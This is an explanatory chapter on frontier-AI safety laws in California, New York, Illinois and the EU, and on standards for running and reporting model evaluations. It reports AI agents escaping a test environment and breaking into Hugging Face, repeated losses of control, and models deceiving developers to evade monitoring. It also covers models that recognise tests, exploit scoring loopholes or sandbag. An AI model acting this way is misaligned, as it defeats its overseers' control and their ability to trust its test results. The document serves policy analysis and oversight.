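SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore leaves out discrimination, privacy and the cumulative effects of many small errors, all of which concerned the people who designed model cards.

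Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework describing their approach to ten subjects. They must review it at least once a year. The subjects include their thresholds and safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators, and who inside the company ensures that staff follow the framework. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

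Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a new model, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A model card or system card containing this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

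**Incident reports.** Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
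- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get a yearly summary of combined, anonymized information from them.

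Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who tell the authorities, or a responsible colleague, that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that it has violated SB 53. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

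Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for breaking these rules.

### New York, Illinois and the European Code

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments aligned it with California's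 law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original applied only to models whose training compute had cost more than $100 million, while the final version adopted California's definition.

Legislators in California and New York had removed the prohibition on dangerous releases. The final New York law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, improves on California's in some respects. It requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and creates an office that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the state can ask for more information without passing another statute.

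Illinois based its law on both. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly outside audit and machine-readable risk summaries. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit requirement as extending the limits of American regulation.

The table compares the three laws with the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice.

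| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; AI Office can seek fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
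| Contents | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | How it handles the same subjects, "in detail" | As in California | Risk levels, safeguards, and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
| Who can read it | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed to reduce risk |
| After a material change | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Send it to the AI Office within five business days |
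| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No section on it | Yes | A promise not to retaliate, alongside EU whistleblower law |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

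The deadlines for incident reports also start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its decision about whether one did.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations matters only if an attorney general wins more than one case or proves many violations in a single case.

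The EU Code's requirements for safety frameworks are also stricter in substance. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under their own criteria. This promise resembles METR's original condition for pausing, which none of the three state laws contains. Meta rejected the Code and has not made this promise to the AI Office, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

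### Companies can rewrite their own rules

SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own. It binds a company to a framework that the company writes and can change at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not specify whether the old or the new version binds the company in the meantime. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model, and publish its explanation several weeks later, which would leave the attorney general to argue that the old version still applied.

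A poor framework may also satisfy the law. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. California's attorney general could argue that the framework therefore fails to describe how xAI applies safeguards. But the dispute would be about whether the document is complete, even if the worry is that a model is dangerous.

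The law may even discourage precise promises. A company risks a fine of up to $1 million if it promises to pause at a particular test score and then doesn't. It is very hard to show that a company broke a promise only to "consider further measures".

The AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. In its summer 2026 edition, no company scored above C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven experts assigned the grades using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They found that five American developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws improved the documents. But some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

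The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause on their own. They described this as a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the grades reflect its choice of subjects and the judgement of seven people. But readers can check the finding about pauses against the companies' own documents.

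Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may become less safe. It added that tests often don't clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one company could not meet the strongest security requirements without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises regular public reports on risk, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

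OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such move and to check first that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

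The companies' reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one developer does little good if its customers and staff move to another. But METR's proposal depended on companies making the promise before they felt pressure to break it. If several companies each reserve the right to match a less careful rival, the first to weaken its safeguards gives the others an excuse to do the same.

The argument from competition also supports a binding rule. A legal duty to withhold dangerous models would apply to every company in a market, so none would lose customers there by obeying it. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both contained such a duty. Its removal left companies relying on promises that they now say they can't keep unless their rivals do the same.

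### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework then required special safeguards against misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, such as deceiving the developer or sabotaging research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

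OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the system card had clarified it. It also admitted having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on indirect ones. The Midas Project countered that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

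OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and published its interpretation with the model. SB 53 protects a company's reasonable, good-faith statements about its conduct, but it doesn't excuse the company for failing to follow its own framework. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI's good faith may not be a complete defence.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No private group can sue for the penalties, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court under SB 53.

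The episode still offers some support for the law. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card, and OpenAI had to answer it in public. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, still thought the law required very little. He described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then follow the plan and be honest about it.

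### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Experts asked again whether OpenAI had properly applied its misalignment safeguards, this time the ones for large-scale internal use (Fortune, 2026).

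California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit singled out one company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent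 reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The maximum fine under SB 53 is much larger, at $1 million, but that law's enforcement clause provides only for fines. The older laws also let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which probably explains at least part of his choice to use them.

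The attack may not have been a "critical safety incident". Hugging Face reported access to five customer datasets but no deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage approaching $1 billion, so only the clause about a model that deceives its developer could apply. OpenAI could argue that escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deception, or that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bonta could reply that hundreds of agents attacked another company for two and a half days, which seems to be the kind of warning the legislature wanted to receive.

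The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of these incidents under SB 53.

A company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents, and California's reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers one. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face before it knew about it. The framework is supposed to address this by describing how the company oversees models it uses internally, but the company again decides how strict that oversight should be.

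### The law as a way to gather evidence

The strongest defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a team led by Scott Singer, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies try different precautions and makes them disclose enough for governments to compare the results and regulate better later.

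On this view, having companies write their own frameworks is partly an advantage. If California had put detailed thresholds into law in 2023, the law might have kept requiring tests that models had outgrown by 2026. Companies must also explain publicly why they weaken a promise, and Anthropic's published reasons give legislators a clearer picture of the competitive pressure on developers.

The argument works only if useful evidence reaches someone who can act on it. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to get the government enough information about serious incidents and build up the organisations that evaluate models. They list several choices the state still has to make, including how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

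If the law covers only a handful of developers, and each changes its models, tests and framework several times a year, it will also be hard to tell which precaution prevented an accident. The law will be better at revealing failures than at measuring how well particular safeguards work. A detailed account of one failure can still be very useful, as aviation investigators have shown for decades.

Several people connected with the Carnegie report now have an interest in how the law works. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the *California Report*, has joined Anthropic. Michael Chen works at the California office that receives the incident reports. The Carnegie report discloses these moves. They don't refute its argument, but the people best qualified to assess the law increasingly work for the companies and the agency it concerns.

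### Fifty states or one Congress

Companies object to state laws mainly because a developer might have to obey fifty different ones. President Trump adopted this argument in an executive order of 11 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

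The complaint is now weaker for frontier models. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions almost word for word, so a company that meets the strictest deadline and writes the most detailed framework can largely satisfy all three states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine now regards the laws as a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that they cover about 40% of the market. Duplicate filings, fees and separate regulators remain a modest nuisance for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

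The laws may face a more serious court challenge, based on the hate-speech ruling that xAI cites against AB 2013. A safety framework resembles social media platforms' reports on hate speech more than a dataset summary does, because a company has to explain which risks it considers serious and how it judges them. California would reply that a company's own safety procedures are facts about its business.

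An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed the bill without it. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he told reporters that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Daily Herald).

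The Senate draft that Stan reported on in September 2026 would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power no state has. That could be a good trade for people who regret the loss of SB 1047, depending on how often officials used the power and whether companies still had to publish their frameworks and protect whistleblowers.

Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their safety framework requirement, American developers that signed the EU Code's safety chapter would still have to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but Americans would have no legal right to read them.

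## Standards for running and reporting evaluations

Safety frameworks depend on tests. A developer that measures its model's knowledge of chemistry badly won't know whether the model has crossed one of its thresholds, and neither will anyone who reads the framework. Researchers and government institutes have written several standards for running tests and reporting the results. The EU requires rigorous testing of models with systemic risk, while California asks the largest developers to summarise their tests and lets them choose the methods.

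### What a reader needs to know

Most tests in model cards are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers can give to different models. A benchmark score means little to a reader who doesn't know what the questions were like. OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version could no longer distinguish the two models.

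The prompt, the exact text testers give the model, also affects results. In 2022 researchers at Stanford tested Meta's model OPT on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. It got 79% right when they presented each possible answer separately, but 30%, little better than guessing, when they listed the answers together. Tools also affect results, since a model that can search the web or run code may solve problems it would otherwise fail.

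Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities. Testers may rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer, or switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous questions. A model can look harmless because the testers didn't try very hard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn about reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on, because users may later get around them.

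A model often answers the same question differently when asked again, so testers should ask several times and explain how they combined the results. If a model completes a task in 20% of attempts, it will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). The 20% figure is closer to an ordinary user's experience, but the 89% figure is a better measure of what a patient attacker could achieve.

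Readers also need a baseline for the score. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

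Even a careful test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the scoring, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but it may have done so even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

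### One score, corrected and compared

Suppose that Norrby, the imaginary company behind the complaints model Heron, gives Heron 100 chemistry questions and it answers 70 correctly. Norrby then searches its training data and finds 20 of the questions there. Heron answered all 20 correctly, so it got 50 of the other 80 right:

50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%

The lower figure is a better guide to how Heron would do on new questions, unless the 20 leaked questions were unusually easy or hard. A rival with a clean score of 66% would rank below Heron on the published figures and above it on the corrected ones.

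Train-test overlap can help or hurt a company, depending on the purpose of the test. Leaked questions help a company that advertises its model's skill at chemistry, but they make the model look more dangerous than it is if the same test is meant to show that it can't help someone make a weapon. For safety tests, weak elicitation is usually the more worrying error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

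Chance also affects the score. The standard error, a measure of how far a score is likely to stray by luck, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a proportion *p* of correct answers to *n* questions. Suppose that Heron scores 70% and a competitor called Egret scores 75%, on 100 questions each, with no leaks:

Heron: √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 points

Egret: √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.3 points

Difference: √(4.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.3 points

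The 5-point gap between the models is smaller than its standard error. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points in Heron's favour to 17 in Egret's, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. Each model would need to answer about 600 questions for a 5-point gap to just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

If both models answered the same 100 questions, Norrby could compare them question by question, which usually gives a more precise result. But even if Egret correctly answered every question that Heron did and five more, the evidence that Egret is better would be fairly weak, because five coin tosses all land the same way up one time in 16.

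Repeating a test reduces random variation from the model's answers, but not from the choice of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose methods that separate different sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty. Even a simple confidence interval would improve most published results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends one for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%.

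Small tests also make good elicitation harder. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from institutes in nine countries and the EU, therefore recommends adjusting the prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final result, though it says the number of questions matters more. A 100-question test might leave 25, and a score of 70% on 25 questions has a standard error of 9 points.

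### From HELM to STREAM

In 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford launched the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests, and some well-known models had no test in common. The team ran 30 models under the same conditions on a shared set of tasks, including 16 central ones. It measured seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and published the prompts and the models' answers. The average model had been tested on about 18% of the central tasks before HELM and on 96% afterwards.

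HELM gave every model the same prompts. This is sensible for ranking models but works less well for finding out how dangerous a model could be, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The International Network therefore recommends the same scoring rules for every model but lets testers vary the prompts when they want to see the best a model can do.

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is a standard for reporting such tests of dangerous ability. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and the team consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

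- **Threat:** which danger the test concerns, what result would confirm or rule it out, and an example question with an answer
- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, how graders marked the answers, and whether anyone checked the graders
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, and the techniques the testers used
- **Performance:** average or best results, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
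- **Baseline:** how human experts did and how the researchers recruited them, or another comparison and the reason for using it
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, predictions about future models, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements

The paper also provides a three-page template. A developer that can't safely publish a detail can show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

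STREAM's checklist has no separate question about train-test overlap. Its criteria also cover only how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet all of them even if the test is poor. McCaslin and colleagues say so and call the standard a first version.

### Three reports against the standard

Reed and colleagues scored the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They assessed each chemical or biological benchmark separately because a company may describe one test well and another badly. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-described test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

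Taken together, the reports were better than these figures suggest. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company, so each company could improve by copying the others. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts.

No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested a model's memory for facts or its ability to plan. With 33 questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

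All three authors had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. Reed and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most tests independently and by sending the results to the companies for comment. They chose companies that already published unusually detailed reports, so the average developer probably did worse. They also thought reporting had become more detailed over time, and their sample does not cover the models of 2026.

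### Reporting standards for other tests

*EvalCards* reviewed 68 papers and proposed a short report meant to cover tests of every kind. The report lists the languages and types of input tested and, for each ability, the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score. It has separate sections for safety tests and outside assessments. When the researchers filled in a card for Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B-Base, they found scores on 11 tests of ability, but no stated metric for six of them and no safety results.

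In *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project despite its name, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) worried that developers would ignore another form, so they wrote software that collects results published elsewhere and flags what is missing. Their framework covers a test's design, the decisions made before and during the run, publication, and later maintenance. It includes whether the testers registered their plans in advance and what they did about leaked questions.

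By June 2026 the software had gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings were usually the maximum length of the model's answer and its "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied about 17% of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

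This is strong evidence of poor record-keeping, but a missing setting doesn't always make a test impossible to repeat. Some models don't let users choose the temperature, for instance. Reuel and colleagues also found that 52% of the 181 sets of comparable results from several organisations differed by more than 5%. This finding needs more caution because their threshold doesn't account for chance. As Heron and Egret show, a five-point difference on a 100-question test could easily be luck.

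Some researchers would rather extend existing guidelines than create new ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes seven fields describing how researchers set up and prompted a model, which medical reporting guidelines could add with little effort. Reports of randomised trials of AI tools, like benchmark reports, can lack such details. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that omits the model's version, temperature and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), so nobody can properly repeat it.

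### What the 13 companies disclosed

The 2025 transparency index assessed whether companies publish test results and whether they release the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the tests.

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 (all but Midjourney) |
| Enough to repeat the capability tests | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Train-test overlap | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at the time of release | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) |
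| Enough to repeat the risk tests | 1 (IBM) |
| Test results showing how well safeguards work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) |
| Enough to repeat the tests of safeguards | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the difference between the capability and risk results to companies' incentives. Companies can use a high mathematics score to sell a model, but publishing a risk could help a customer who later sues. Timing may also have lowered the count for risk tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro includes these tests, but the index gives a point only if a company publishes the results when it releases the model.

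The lack of figures for train-test overlap is harder to excuse. A company could publish the percentage of test questions that leaked into the training data, and the model's score without them, without revealing where it got its data. Measuring overlap takes some judgement, because a training document may contain a paraphrase of a question or only its answer, but a company could state its method and give an approximate figure.

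### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To find and reduce systemic risks, developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Annex XI requires them to document their evaluation criteria, their metrics and how they looked for the model's limitations.

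The Act doesn't name a benchmark, a minimum number of questions or an acceptable margin of error. It also relies on standardised protocols, which still only partly exist for many risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice adds some detail for companies that sign it.

Measure 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art, with methods that suit the model and the risk. These methods may include sets of questions, longer tasks, adversarial testing, simulations, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. During development, they run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

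Appendix 3 sets the standard for the full evaluations. According to the International Network, companies must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result reflects the model's behaviour in the test rather than a flaw in the method, such as leaked questions. It has external validity if the result is also evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get a consistent result.

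The appendix also requires testers to elicit the model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art, to match the efforts that people misusing the model could realistically make, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Signatories must test their safeguards and give qualified staff enough access, computing power and time. In many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators.

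The company reports the results to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Reed and colleagues couldn't find examples of this kind in any public report.

If Norrby had trained Heron with enough computing power to reach the EU's threshold and had signed the Code, it would have to show the AI Office more than the 70% score. It would also have to show that it had tried seriously to draw out Heron's knowledge of chemistry and that the questions were relevant to a real danger. An official could also ask why Norrby had counted 20 leaked questions. But the Code sets no maximum standard error, so Norrby and the Office could still disagree about whether 100 questions were enough.

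### The missing European standards

A European harmonised standard could settle some of these arguments, and developers that follow one are presumed to comply. Article 55 allows developers to rely on the Code until such a standard is published.

No harmonised standard for testing general-purpose models existed when the duty began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed their first deadline, April 2025, even for that work. Companies, consumer groups and national standards bodies all take part in drafting, which gives standards broad support but slows the process. The delay leaves the AI Office with a lot of influence over what "state of the art" means in practice.

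### California leaves the method to the company

SB 53 doesn't specify a test method for the risk summaries that large developers must publish. Developers don't have to report the number of questions or runs, the uncertainty in the results, the prompts, or the train-test overlap. A company could probably comply with a short statement that it had tested whether the model could help with chemical weapons and found that the model fell below the threshold in its framework.

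Norrby might break the law's ban on misleading statements if it called Heron safe while knowing that its testers had barely tried to elicit the model's abilities. An outsider would struggle to prove that without the details that SB 53 lets Norrby leave out.

A company may also commit itself to more than the law requires. SB 53 requires each developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. If the developer writes that it follows a particular standard for every test, California's attorney general can enforce that commitment.

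### Guidance from NIST and its AI centre

The most obvious national standards for an American company to cite come from NIST. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. To develop them, CAISI drew on its experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations.

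Some responses asked NIST to do more. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil-rights groups praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and hoped NIST would expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on its authors' research into the reliability of AI agents. An agent that books the right flight nine times in ten may have a good average score but still be too unreliable to use.

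The International Network's July 2026 guide builds on the NIST draft and adds advice for outside evaluators. It recommends that they keep full logs, compare automated graders with human ones, and check whether the model cheated, for example by finding the answers online. The guide does not bind developers, but it may influence what the AI Office expects under Article 55, because the EU belongs to the network.

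NIST has since moved beyond benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents an August draft with a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to the systems they use. In November the AI centre, now called CAISSI, sought comments on a draft about "uplift", as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, but they test more directly whether a model would help someone cause harm, which is the main concern of most safety frameworks.

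The agency has also begun running tests itself to deal with leaked questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the programme, AI Technology Evaluation, would grade models on exclusive data. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so nobody has to rely on developers' own figures for the overlap between test questions and training data. The programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it won't soon replace the many public tests in companies' model cards.

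Government agencies can also help build tests for particular dangers. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark built in partnership with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Would the law freeze a young science?

Many researchers are reluctant to put test methods into law because the methods keep changing. SecureBio published its recommended version of the virology test only after OpenAI had released its report on o3. A law written a few months earlier might have required the easier version, which showed no difference between o3 and o1. HELM's fixed prompts were an advance in 2022 but would be a poor way to test an agent that works for hours with a web browser and a code editor.

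A fixed test also lets developers know what to train for. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It also points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. If a legislature named one benchmark, every developer would have a strong reason to do this, and scores could rise without models becoming safer or more capable in practice.

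These are good reasons not to name a benchmark in a statute, but much weaker reasons to avoid rules about reporting. The formula for a standard error won't go out of date when models improve, and readers will still need to know how many questions a test had and how many times the developer ran it. McCaslin and colleagues cite a useful precedent from medicine, the CONSORT guidelines, which specify what researchers should report about a clinical trial but leave them free to choose which treatment to test.

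Developers can report confidence intervals and the number of runs without helping an attacker. Companies may object that even a reporting rule can do harm, because other details of a weapons test might help an attacker and test questions lose their value once published. ISED accepts both points and recommends withholding dangerous material and a large share of the test questions. STREAM already lets an independent party confirm details that are too dangerous for the developer to publish.

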